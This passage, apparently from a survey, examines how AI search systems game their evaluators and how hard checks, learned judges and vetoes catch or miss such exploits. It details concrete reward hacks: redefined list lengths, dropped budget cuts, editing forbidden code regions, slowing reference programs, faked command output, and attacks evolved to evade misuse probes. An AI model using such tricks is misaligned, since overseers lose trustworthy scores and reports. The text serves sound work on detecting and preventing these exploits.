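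A perfect reading of the X-rays would not have resolved the complaint about novelty, just as Lean's kernel couldn't help with the easy version of Erdős's problem 124. The laboratory had tested whether it could make certain compounds, but readers took the result to mean that no one had made them before. Szymanski and colleagues now say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

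The correction gives no corresponding figure for the 17 targets the A-Lab reported as failures. Some of the powders from those attempts may contain the target compound. If the A-Lab planned further experiments from its own readings, it would then keep trying new recipes for a compound it had already made.

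## Judges that inspect what has passed

The A-Lab's trained model determined the final result for each powder. A judge with a veto also acts last, but it has less power because it can only reject candidates that have passed a hard check. People add a veto because generators keep producing candidates that score well in ways the check's designer didn't foresee.

### Two exploits of readable checks

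A mathematician in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reported that AlphaEvolve had written a program with its own type of list and had changed what "length" meant for that type. In Python, a programmer can define a type that behaves like an ordinary list, except that taking its length runs code the programmer has written.

On the 10 × 10 grid, such a program could return seven real points in a list whose length evaluates to 1,000. A triple test that loops over the points finds no three on a line. The evaluator then uses the list's length as the score and records 1,000 points on a grid that has room for 100. The rule "score = number of points" was readable and correct, but the candidate supplied the code that did the counting. An evaluator that first copies the points into an ordinary list avoids the problem.

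The second case is *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, by Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026). While a language model reads a prompt, it stores some numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). For long prompts this store, the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. The researchers evolved policies for discarding most of the cache without spoiling the model's answers. A policy scores every token and keeps the k best, where k is the budget, set to 12% of the tokens at its strictest.

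The last line of such a policy was `return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`. The function `argpartition` reorders the token positions so that the k highest-scoring come last, and `[-k:]` keeps only those. With scores of 3, 9, 1, 7 and 5 and k = 2, the reordered positions might be 2, 0, 4, 3, 1 (counting from 0). The line then returns 3 and 1, the positions of the scores 7 and 9.

In two of four runs, the language model dropped `[-k:]`. The policy then returned every position and discarded nothing. It scored 95.6 on a benchmark of long prompts, where a model with its full cache scores 95.7. The evaluator measured only the quality of the answers, and nothing in it required the number of tokens kept to equal the budget. Poudel and colleagues added one line:

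`assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget`

This stops any program that keeps too many or too few tokens. After they also restored the missing cut, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The policy they eventually published scores 84.6.

Even a one-line repair needs care. A program could satisfy it by returning the same position k times, so the full rule also requires the positions to be different and to exist. The repair can also reject good policies. The published policy keeps tokens in chunks of 20, so when a 4,096-token prompt has a budget of 491, it keeps 24 chunks, or 480 tokens, and would fail. The researchers therefore require the exact number only from policies that choose tokens individually.

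An exploit can also take advantage of the system around the evaluator. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that detect misuse from the internal activity of Google's language model. The team used AlphaEvolve to design the probes and to improve a prompt for writing attacks that get past them. In some early runs, the attacks became so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing responses as successes. The team changed the rule to count them as failures.

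Kramár and colleagues say such surprises were common. They recommend starting with a small run, comparing the score with measurements that the search isn't optimising, and repairing the evaluator before a larger run.

### Vesper's second agent

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system that uses a language model to detect exploits instead of relying on people to notice them. Vesper works much like AlphaEvolve, but its generator is a coding agent that can read files, run programs and fix its own errors before submitting a candidate. After the evaluator scores the candidate, a separate agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. If this agent suspects an exploit, Vesper keeps the candidate out of the pool of parents for later programs.

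The test problem was packing 26 circles into a unit square. Two OpenAI models served as generators, the strong gpt-5.2-codex and the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini. The cheaper model always did the inspecting. Some runs also let the generator search a database of earlier attempts. Each version had two runs of 40 million tokens.

| Generator | Database | Flagged | Candidates per run, with and without veto | Best score with veto | Best score without |
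|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | no | 7.8% | 338, 452 | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Strong | yes | 16.6% | 568, 742 | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| Cheap | no | 0% | 101, 110 | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| Cheap | yes | 0% | 87, 90 | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The best score was lower with the veto in three of the four comparisons and higher in none, yet Ishibashi and colleagues write that the veto helped the strong generator. For the first row, they also report 29 flagged candidates out of 352 in the text but 26 out of 338 in the table. With two runs per version, the differences in score could easily be chance. The loss of about a quarter of the strong generator's candidates is probably real, since the inspections used part of the token budget.

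The exploits were certainly real. Without the veto, the strong generator produced "packings" with scores above ten billion. To report a best score for those runs, the researchers simply ignored everything above 3. This sounds crude, but one can prove that it never excludes a real packing. The circles don't overlap and the square has area 1, so the squares of the radii add up to at most 1/π. For a given sum of squares, 26 numbers have the largest sum when they are all equal, which gives

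$$\sum r_i \le \sqrt{26 \sum r_i^2} \le \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88.$$

A limit of 3 inside the evaluator would have kept these exploits out of the parent pool with no extra effort, even if no one knew how they worked.

Ishibashi and colleagues didn't measure how many exploits their agent missed or how many honest programs it flagged, but the table gives some evidence about misses. No score above 3 survived in the runs with the veto, although in the second row the agent flagged an average of 92 candidates per run. If all 92 had impossible scores and the agent independently missed one such exploit in 20, there would be a 99% chance that at least one got through. So either the agent rarely misses blatant exploits, or many of the 92 didn't have impossible scores.

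A subtle exploit wouldn't show up this way. The best score, 2.63599, is slightly above the 2.63598 that ShinkaEvolve's packing reached under an exact check. The higher score may come from a better packing, or the evaluator may have tolerated tiny overlaps.

The paper's most quoted finding, that more capable models produce more exploits, comes from comparing only two models on one problem. The zeros for the cheap generator are believable, because its runs without the veto also contained no impossible scores.

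### False alarms and strange discoveries

Another study gives some idea of how often such judges are wrong. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three strong models to pass the tests of 1,968 computing tasks without doing the work. A language model then classified 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as exploits. The researchers checked 49 of the affected tasks by hand and found no false alarms. This is reassuring, but the judge had few chances to flag an honest program by mistake, because nearly every program came from an agent told to cheat.

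In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), the judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of honest runs, so each judge must have flagged at least that share. A veto with the same false-alarm rate would do the most harm when exploits are rare, which is also when it is least needed. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits. If 80 of 1,000 passing candidates are exploits, it removes 72 of them and 32 honest programs. If only 10 are exploits, it removes 9 of them and about 35 honest programs, so about four out of five removals are mistakes.

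The legitimate programs a judge removes are probably not a random sample. Late in the search for better probes, the best programs acquired comments about "Holographic Attention" and "frequency modulators", which Kramár and colleagues attribute to a prompt that asked the generator for crazy ideas. A judge could plausibly reject the code because of those comments, but the program they took from the end of that run had a test error of 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the standard design it started from.

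Such mistakes are much easier to find than those of a pre-filter, because a vetoed candidate already has a score. If the system stores vetoed candidates, an auditor can start with the ones that would have set a record. Vesper's agent flagged between 26 and 92 programs per run with the strong generator, few enough for one person to read.

### Which exploits survive

A judge's veto leaves the hard check's guarantee intact, by the acceptance argument. But the exploits the judge is meant to catch have already passed the check, so no later step will stop the ones it misses. Those exploits enter the archive with high scores, and the generator learns from them.

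Suppose 90 of the first 100 exploits are blatant and 10 are disguised. The judge catches 95% of the blatant exploits but only 10% of the disguised ones, so on average 4.5 blatant and 9 disguised exploits survive. If each survivor leads to ten more of its kind, the next round has 45 blatant and 90 disguised exploits. The judge's overall catch rate falls from about 87% in the first round to 38% in the second and 12% in the third, although neither the judge nor the generator has changed. Measuring the judge only at the start would therefore greatly overestimate its catch rate in later rounds.

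If the judge missed 13% of exploits at random, its miss rate would stay the same, because the missed exploits would have nothing in common for the generator to copy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found the same contrast in training, where artificial judges with random errors suppressed exploits at least as well as real judges of similar or higher accuracy.

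A single undetected invalid program can make a search lose a genuine solution. Poudel and colleagues also ran a search of 1,500 rounds, again without enforcing the number of tokens kept. By round 1,073, it had found a policy based on the same three signals as the one they later published, with a score about half a point lower. By round 1,264, a program that discarded no tokens had replaced it as the best, and the search lost the genuine policy. This time, the language model had removed `[-k:]` from a part of the file that it wasn't supposed to edit. Comments marked the part it could change, but OpenEvolve, the open-source search program the team used, didn't reject edits elsewhere. Its standard prompt also didn't mention the markers.

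### A critic before the search

AlphaEvolve's interface also uses a language model to look for exploits, but before any candidates exist. When a user sets up an experiment, a critique agent reads the setup, including the evaluation function, and looks for weaknesses. Its prompt includes patterns that the AlphaEvolve team had seen lead to exploits. The user gets a report in ordinary language, can test the evaluator on the starting program, and can correct it before starting a search that may take days.

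In terms of the five places, the critic reviews the specification and its check. It can't discard a discovery, and its advice takes effect only if the user changes the evaluator, which leaves a visible edit. It also reads one short setup, whereas Vesper's agent has to read hundreds of programs.

The 11 mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* ran more than 2,300 experiments with this interface. The critic was good at spotting common mistakes, but exploits still turned up often during the searches. One participant said that when a search seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. The study doesn't compare experiments with and without the critic, and it calls the evidence for such aids limited.

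A critic can miss exploits because a list of known ones doesn't help with new ones, and an exploit such as redefining the list type is hard to foresee from the evaluator alone. The mathematicians dealt with this by running short experiments first. They looked at pictures of what the programs had constructed, corrected the evaluator and started again.

### Writing the exploit into the check

The repairs to the cache and probe evaluators each turned an observed exploit into a rule. Unlike a veto, such a rule gives the same verdict on every later copy of the exploit, and anyone can read it, dispute it or run it on the whole archive. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU programs, publishes a table of exploits with the defence against each. For example, some programs stopped doing the calculation after passing the first correctness test, and others hid work where the timer didn't measure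 it.

Zhong and colleagues automated the process with three language-model agents. A *hacker* tries to pass the test without solving the task, and a *fixer* changes the test to block whatever the hacker found. A *solver* then attempts the task without exploiting the test. If the solver fails, the system undoes the change, because the new test may be rejecting correct work. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

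The hacker may read the test's code, which makes a big difference. KernelBench scores a GPU program by its speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. One hacker raised this ratio to 93,862 by finding the reference program in memory and slowing it down with pointless matrix multiplications. Hackers that couldn't read the test never found this exploit in 49 attempts.

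The researchers then asked a stronger model to carry out exploits that others had published. On KernelBench, its success rate fell from 62% with the original tests to 0% with the repaired ones. On Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50% to 39%. KernelBench's tasks share one evaluator, so a repair made for one protects them all. Terminal Bench has a different test for each task, and agents have more ways to tamper with the computer they work on. In a similar collection, one task was to set up a virtual screen with three resolutions, and the test ran a standard command that lists them. Some agents replaced the command with a script that printed the three lines. Others installed fake software packages, which a repair to the command wouldn't stop.

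A fixer can also be too strict. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues saved computing time by using one reference solution in place of the solver. That solution didn't use a standard function for loading compiled code, so nothing stopped the fixer from banning the function along with the real exploits. A veto on using the function would do the same harm, but an engineer can find and delete the fixer's ban in the code.

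The learned models in this process write the check, but they don't judge any candidate once the check is finished. The check is still only as readable as the code they write. Anyone reviewing one repaired KernelBench test, for example, has to read patches written for 13 other tasks.

Explaining a rejection to the generator is also safer when the rejection comes from a rule rather than a learned judge. *EvoRank* (Patel and Patel, 2026) evolved programs that rank hotels in search results. When a program broke a rule, the next prompt described the error so the generator could avoid it. If the generator is told "you kept 4,096 tokens and the budget is 491", it can satisfy the rule only by keeping fewer tokens, whereas it can respond to a learned judge's explanation that the code looks suspicious by making the code look less suspicious.

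### When a rule is enough

A rule is enough for the packing problem and the cache policies, because the requirement fits on one line, takes almost no time to test, and covers exploits that nobody has thought of yet. A judge's veto would add only costs and false alarms.

Neither method helps when a program scores high by luck. In EvoRank's first series of searches, scores rose steadily on the small set of queries used for selection. On about 60,000 other queries, the best evolved program beat its starting point by 0.0002, while the selection scores had a margin of error of at least 0.007. Only testing on new data exposed the problem, because the program contained no trick for a judge to find and broke no rule that a programmer could add.

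A veto is most useful when people can spot an exploit but can't list all its forms. For instance, there are endless ways to write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns memorised answers. Hidden tests catch many such programs, but *EvilGenie* (2025) found honest solutions that failed a hidden test and cheating solutions that passed them all. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), agents could look up a benchmark's answers on the web. *Evo-Bench* scanned for known patterns, judged that this wasn't reliable enough, and also had a language model read the complete record of every run.

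*CUDA-L1* (2025) combines a veto with a database of known exploits. While it trains a model to write faster GPU code, a second model inspects a program only if the score suddenly jumps. The second model is shown the three known exploits that most resemble the new program. People can read these cases but can't see how the model weighs them. An exploit that raises the score gradually would never trigger an inspection.

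## Judges inside the score or with the last word

A judge with a veto can only remove candidates. If its grade counts towards the score, it can also promote them, and a candidate with a poor measured result may win because the judge graded it highly. The harm a wrong grade can do depends mostly on the rule that combines it with the measurements.

### Gates and weighted sums

Suppose a system evolves programs, runs each one on ten tests, and has a language model grade the clarity of the code from 0 to 1. A *weighted sum* turns the two results into one score, such as

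$$S = 0.6\,T + 0.4\,G,$$

where T is the share of tests passed and G is the grade.

| Program | Tests passed | Grade | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| B | 10 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.88 |

Program C wins although it fails two tests, and the generator will receive it as an example to build on. A *gate* is a test that a candidate must pass before anything else counts. If the rule is "pass all ten tests, then compare grades", C is eliminated and the judge only compares A and B. It grades B higher, and even if that is a mistake, the system still ends up with a program that passes every test.

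In the weighted sum, each test is worth 0.06 and the judge's full range is worth 0.4. A program that passes four tests with full marks for clarity (0.64) therefore beats one that passes all ten with a grade of zero (0.60). To keep any grade from outweighing a single test, the judge's weight would have to be less than a tenth of the tests' weight, or about 0.09 if the two add up to 1. The sum would then rank programs by tests first and by grade second. Like Google Cloud's penalties for failed tests, it would also rank the programs that a gate would reject, which is useful early in a search, when no program passes every test.

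Using the judge to break ties works well when programs are scored on ten tests, but two running times are almost never equal, so the designer has to decide which differences to ignore. A tolerance of 10% can make the ranking circular. If three programs take 100, 108 and 116 milliseconds, the first ties with the second and the second with the third. The judge may then prefer the third to the second and the second to the first, while the first beats the third on speed. Sorting the times into fixed bands avoids this.

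*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compares how concise and simple two models' proofs are only if both proofs are correct. Without this gate, the elegant-looking wrong proofs that models often write when they fail to solve a problem would get high marks for style. The paper also found that asking a model for better style often made its proofs somewhat less correct, which a weighted sum of correctness and style could reward.

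A gate is only as reliable as its test, which can itself be a learned judge. AlphaEvolve, for example, can discard programs that a language model grades poorly. Petrov and colleagues use a language model to compare the final answer with the known one and then decide whether the argument is complete. This filter was right on 93.5% of 200 solutions, so some of the elegant wrong proofs probably still get through.

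### Why a search finds the judge's errors

As with noisy measurements, a search that keeps the candidate with the highest grade selects partly for errors in the candidate's favour. Say that true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that each grade is the true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 10. The grades then have a standard deviation of about 14.1. The highest of n grades is on average

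$$50 + 14.1\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Quality and error vary equally here, so each accounts for half of the winner's lead over the average.

| Candidates | Winner's grade | Winner's true quality | True quality if 1 candidate in 1,000 is an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 61 | 60 |
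| 100 | 85 | 68 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 27 |

When errors are purely random, more searching widens the gap between the winner's grade and its actual quality from 11 to 23 points, but the winner keeps getting better.

The last column adds rare exploits, which are worthless but get the highest grade. The chance that at least one appears is 1% among ten candidates and 63% among a thousand. With a thousand candidates, the search now does worse than picking one at random. Testing the judge on a hundred ordinary candidates would probably not reveal the problem, since nine times out of ten the sample would contain no exploit.

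Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Reward models are judges trained on people's preferences, which companies use to train chatbots. In the experiment, one fixed reward model took the place of the people and supplied the "true" scores, and the researchers trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised a chatbot's answers against an imitation, the true score first rose and then fell. They expressed the pressure of the search as a *KL divergence*, which measures how far selection shifts the output from what the generator would ordinarily produce. Picking the best of n candidates gives

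$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or about 5.9 for a thousand candidates.

Their study left open how the result depends on the amount of data used to train the judge. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here σ is the spread of true quality, M the number of pairwise comparisons the judge learned from, and p the share of candidates that are relevant to a given task. The K term limits the possible gain from a search of a given pressure, even with a perfect judge. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different candidates, and the best of 2M random draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the average.

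More training data therefore raises the limit very slowly. If every candidate is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit by about a quarter. Searching harder without more data gains nothing once K exceeds the logarithm. In this model, a run with a million candidates, like FunSearch's, would be past that point if its judge were trained on 100,000 comparisons.

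The model pessimistically assumes that the judge has no information about candidates it has never compared, but it also leaves out exploits, which is optimistic. Still, when Aouad and colleagues trained judges of three sizes on up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula's predicted dependence on data explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The "true" scores again came from a larger reward model, so the experiments measured how well one learned judge stands in for another.

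A generator finds some exploits sooner than others. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a learned judge as the only source of reward. Beforehand, they planted 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, in the model's training examples. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where any kind spread, the one with the highest product spread first. The kind the judge accepted most often spread first in only six of those runs.

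A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether the model would exploit it. Of two related judges, the model exploited the more accurate one (98%) in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one (93%) in only one. Exploits never spread on easy problems. On hard ones, an accepted exploit is often the only success in a group of attempts, so training gives it a lot of weight. Most discovery problems are hard in this sense. However, the model almost never produced exploits unless Lyu and colleagues had planted them, and runs without planted exploits showed no exploitation in 300 training steps.

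### A verifier fooled through its soft check

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Meta that tests AI assistants in a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference list written by people, and ignores actions that only read information. Hard checks confirm that the assistant used the right tools in the right order and replied to the right email. A language model then performs a *soft check*, judging whether the email's text is equivalent to the reference text. An assistant has to pass every check, so a well-written email can't make up for a wrong recipient.

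On 450 hand-labelled runs, 99% of those the verifier passed were successful, and it passed 95% of the successful runs. When a language model judged the whole run by itself, only 53% of the runs it passed were successful. The combined verifier did much better because exact rules settled most of the questions.

Froger and colleagues then used an early version of the verifier to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Some tasks only require answering a question, such as which city most of the user's friends live in. The only action to check is the message with the answer, and the hard checks can confirm that the assistant sent it but not that the answer is right. On these tasks, the language model's soft check effectively decided whether the answer passed, although it was formally one condition among several. The assistant learned to fill the message with increasingly complex code, and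 the language model began to accept wrong answers.

The fix was another soft check, in which the language model also judges the style of the message, whatever the task. This stopped the exploit in later experiments. But the same kind of judge still makes the decision, so a different kind of confusing message might still work. For questions with a one-word answer, a program could look for the word and limit the length of the message. This check would be readable, but it would reject "München" if the reference answer was "Munich".

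### Evolution with only a judge

Many qualities have no hard check. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, argue that evolutionary search can work anyway if the judge gets precise questions. In their system, MADE, a language model first splits a vague request into requirements that are either met or not. "Make a good chart" might become questions such as "Is it a scatter plot?" and "Does it have a title?" A small model writes four candidates, and a stronger one, GPT-4o, marks each requirement 0 or 1 and explains what is missing. Each candidate's score is the average of its marks. The better half of the candidates become parents, the small model revises them using the explanations, and the cycle repeats up to three times.

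| Benchmark | Measure | Comparison | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI (software projects) | Requirements met | 39.9% | 61.9% |
| InfoBench, hard set (instructions) | Answers meeting every constraint | 72% | 95% |
| BigGen (reasoning and language) | Average grade out of 5 | 4.28 | 4.90 |
| MatPlotBench (charts) | Average grade out of 100 | 46.2 | 59.9 |

The baseline for DevAI is GPT-Pilot, another software-writing system. For the others, the baseline is a single attempt by a small model, so part of MADE's advantage comes from having several attempts to choose from.

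The grades for BigGen and MatPlotBench come from MADE's own judge. The search kept the candidates that this judge graded highly, so we would expect high final grades whether or not people would find the results better. For the other two benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues don't mention a separate grader. They tested the judge's consistency by adding noise to the charts and making the model's output more random, and its grades hardly changed. But a judge that always overrates colourful charts is also consistent, and a search would exploit that bias more reliably because it is consistent.

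On DevAI, however, three rounds of evolution lowered the share of projects that met all their requirements from 3.64% to 1.82%, even as the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% to 61.9%. DevAI has 55 projects, so this is a fall from two projects to one and may be chance. But a weighted sum would also be expected to produce this pattern. An average gives the same credit for a title as for the feature that makes a program useful, so the search can raise the score by meeting easy requirements.

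Once the request is split into written requirements, a few lines of code can check simple ones such as "the chart has a title", though the experiments didn't do this. With such checks, the judge would be needed only for requirements that code can't check, as in Gaia2.

### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

Google DeepMind's Aletheia gives a learned judge the last word on mathematical proofs, without using a proof checker. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all built on the Gemini model. A Generator writes a proof in ordinary language, a Verifier looks for mistakes, and a Reviser corrects them. The cycle ends when the Verifier approves a proof or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

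The model can catch its own mistakes because the Verifier receives the finished proof without the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long train of thought may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. With this separation, Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 Mathematical Olympiad-style problems, and human graders gave these 98.3% of the marks. It answered fewer than 60% of the exercises for PhD students, and over 82% of those answers were correct.

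Open problems were another matter. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Aletheia in December 2025 on 700 problems by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The Verifier approved 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them:

- 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 (25%) were correct proofs of something Erdős hadn't meant to ask.
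- 13 (6.5%) correctly answered the intended question.

The fall from 98% is partly due to how few of the answers were correct. The Verifier's recall is unknown, because nobody graded the answers it rejected, but suppose it approved 90% of the correct ones. The 63 approved answers that were at least technically correct would then have come from about 70, and the Verifier would have approved 137 of the other 630, or 22%. If four out of five answers had been correct, about 94% of the approvals by a judge with these same error rates would have been right. The Erdős run also used a substantially weaker version of Gemini than the January 2026 model behind the Olympiad and PhD results.

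The 50 misread questions involve a different kind of error. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the easiest reading to answer, even when an expert would have seen that it couldn't be the intended one. The Verifier didn't prevent this, and a Lean kernel wouldn't have either, since it accepted a proof of the easy version of problem 124. Sometimes the source was wrong. Aletheia solved problem 75, a non-trivial question, exactly as the database stated it, and experts then found that Erdős himself had misstated it in his paper.

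Only four of the 13 still count as new results. Eight turned out to have solutions in the literature already, and Feng and colleagues later moved another from the new results to the rediscoveries. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) adds that 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proving theorems, because the 13 include solutions found by literature search and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

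When a learned judge has the last word, its track record is usually the only reason to believe the result. Written proofs are an exception, because an expert can find a gap in one without knowing why the judge missed it. But experts are scarce. Aletheia's run took a week, and the first round of human grading lasted until 21 December. Checking whether the correct answers were new and addressed the intended question took the longest.

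### Later results

Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions based on different Gemini models. Both returned answers to the same six questions and none to the other four. According to most of the experts consulted, one version got four of its six right and the other got five, so nine of the twelve approved answers were correct. Each of the six questions had at least one correct answer, but the headline result of six out of ten relies on people having chosen the better answer for each question.

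These answers had also passed a second learned judge, a prompt that asked Gemini to review each proof for a leading journal. This judge rejected one answer outright, and Aletheia then left that question unanswered. It marked two others as fixable, and the system revised them. Experts accepted one of the revised answers, but the other still had a critical flaw. It relied on a rule about manifolds that holds only under finiteness conditions, which the proof had not established.

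The experts disagreed about question 8. Five of seven accepted the proof and two considered it incomplete, although none of them had found an error. They differed on how much detail a proof needs, which any judge of informal proofs has to decide. The wording of the judge's instructions can make a large difference. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) had a single model grade the same proofs under different prompts. With one prompt, it accepted 91% of the correct proofs, but only 32% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With another, it accepted only 57% of the correct proofs, but 77% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

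Generators have since improved a lot. None of Aletheia's four new Erdős results was worth a research paper by itself, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model has disproved a famous conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. Better generators make a judge's approvals more reliable even if the judge stays the same, because more of the answers it evaluates are correct.

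## Whether a readable check makes the system's aim readable

As generators improve, the risk is no longer only wrong results. A capable model might also pursue a goal of its own that nobody could read from its parameters. A system like FunSearch seems to avoid this problem because a short program that anyone can read determines what counts as success.

### The argument for external search

The argument has four premises:

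1. People can keep the search outside the learned models, in a loop with a readable rule for choosing what to keep.
2. In such a loop, the learned models only propose candidates or rank them.
3. The loop gets strong results by trying many candidates and keeping the best, so no model has to plan how to bring about an outcome.
4. A hidden goal is dangerous only in something that plans.

If all four are true, the system as a whole aims at whatever its rule rewards, and anyone can read the rule. FunSearch fits this description best. Its generator, Codey, is given two functions, writes a third and keeps no memory of it. FunSearch found the 512-point cap set by applying a fixed rule to about a million samples, so Codey didn't have to plan it.

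In a written exchange in September 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, discussed how far such a design could go. Yudkowsky thinks powerful AI will be extremely hard to make safe, but he conceded that a "shallow mind" might be enough if saving the world took only a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach. This system would memorise a huge number of simple patterns in proofs and combine them with a deep search. He wasn't sure it would work, and he warned that separating the search from the pattern recognition isn't a general way to make AI safe.

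*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies a similar idea to AI in general. Drexler expects AI development to lead to many specialised services, which together could do anything an all-purpose agent could, including developing new services. Developers could test each service separately and have competing services check one another's proposals. They could also limit the information a service receives, the size of its model and what it retains between tasks. Drexler argues that such limits can work even if nobody understands what goes on inside the model. He later described an "open agency", in which some models generate proposals, others criticise them to help select among them, and separate agents carry out the selected ones.

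David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more demanding check for guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, a mathematical model of the world, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification in that model. People would then have to trust the world model as well as the specification.

*The spectrum* (2022), by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought, also favours systems made of readable parts, but differs on how to select them. It distinguishes supervising outcomes, which means adjusting a system according to how well its results turn out, from supervising process, which means checking that each step makes sense in itself. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for unfolding it, not because they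 had watched similar telescopes succeed.

By this distinction, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve supervise outcomes. People can read the scoring rule, but the systems keep a candidate because of its score, whether or not the steps that produced the candidate made sense. Ought expects capable systems to game any such measure eventually, and the exploits of fixed scorers are small examples of this. Drexler's services fall between process and outcome supervision, because each has a clear role but developers train it on results.

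### The choices a check leaves open

A check settles only what its rule mentions. There are about 5.4 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 of the 100 points on the 10 × 10 grid. Suppose that 1,024 of these sets pass the triple test, that the system has found them all, and that a learned judge picks the one to publish. Choosing between two equally likely options is worth one *bit*, and choosing one of N is worth log₂ N bits. The whole choice is then worth

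$$\log_2(5.4\times10^{20}) \approx 69 \text{ bits},$$

of which the judge contributes log₂ 1,024 = 10 and the triple test the other 59.

The count measures how much the judge chooses but doesn't capture the consequences of the choice. All 1,024 sets solve the puzzle equally well, so the judge's ten bits are harmless. If the candidates were 1,024 programs for a bank, one might contain a security hole that the tests don't cover, and ten bits would be enough to select that program.

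A pre-filter usually narrows the valid candidates much less. If its recall is r, it narrows them by log₂(1/r) bits, which is 0.3 bits for a recall of 80% and 2.3 bits for 20%. Besides saving discoveries, high recall therefore has the advantage of leaving the judge little influence over which valid candidates survive.

Ought describes a business adviser with a similar gap. The adviser imitates decisions that people judge good before seeing the results, but when several options look about equally good, a black-box predictor of long-term results picks one. With eight such options, the predictor makes a three-bit choice that nobody can explain.

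The simplest remedy is to choose at random from the candidates that pass. This removes the judge's influence but also discards any information its grades carry about quality. The table compares three ways of choosing among 1,000 candidates that passed the hard check, using the earlier example of a noisy judge and an average true quality of 50. The last column assumes that, on average, one candidate in 1,000 is a worthless exploit with the highest grade.

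| Rule | Judge's choice | True quality | True quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest grade | 10 bits | 73 | 27 |
| Draw from the top tenth | 3.3 bits | 62 | 62 |
| Draw from all | 0 bits | 50 | 50 |

Drawing from the top tenth keeps about half of the improvement in quality and a third of the judge's bits. It also protects against rare exploits, because if one of 100 candidates is an exploit, a draw will pick it only 1% of the time.

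The generator still influences a random choice. If 1,000 of the 1,024 valid programs use the same method because the generator tends to write them that way, the draw will pick that method about 98% of the time. A generator that submitted many near-copies of one program would also improve that program's chances. Filtering out near-copies can reintroduce a learned judge, as in ShinkaEvolve.

The alternative is to leave fewer choices open. If 1,024 programs differ only in their comments, variable names and spacing, a simple formatting tool can turn them all into the same program. FunSearch narrows its outputs in advance by letting the model write only one function. But a narrow format can exclude good results. Requiring whole-number coordinates rules out some arrangements of points and lines, and rounding to half-integers may have kept AlphaEvolve from matching a record in matrix multiplication.

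The written rule describes only 59 of the 69 bits, so it doesn't fully specify what the system is selecting for. The published result is still valid, because every candidate in the draw has passed the check.

### Steering through the archive

By the acceptance argument, a pre-filter can't get a bad candidate accepted. It can still influence the search, because it determines which candidates get tested, and the generator learns from the tested candidates in the archive.

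Suppose two methods, A and B, work equally well, and the generator starts by using each in half of its programs. The judge passes 80% of the programs that use A and 60% of those that use B. If each round imitates the programs that got through the round before, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 4/3 per round. After ten rounds it is

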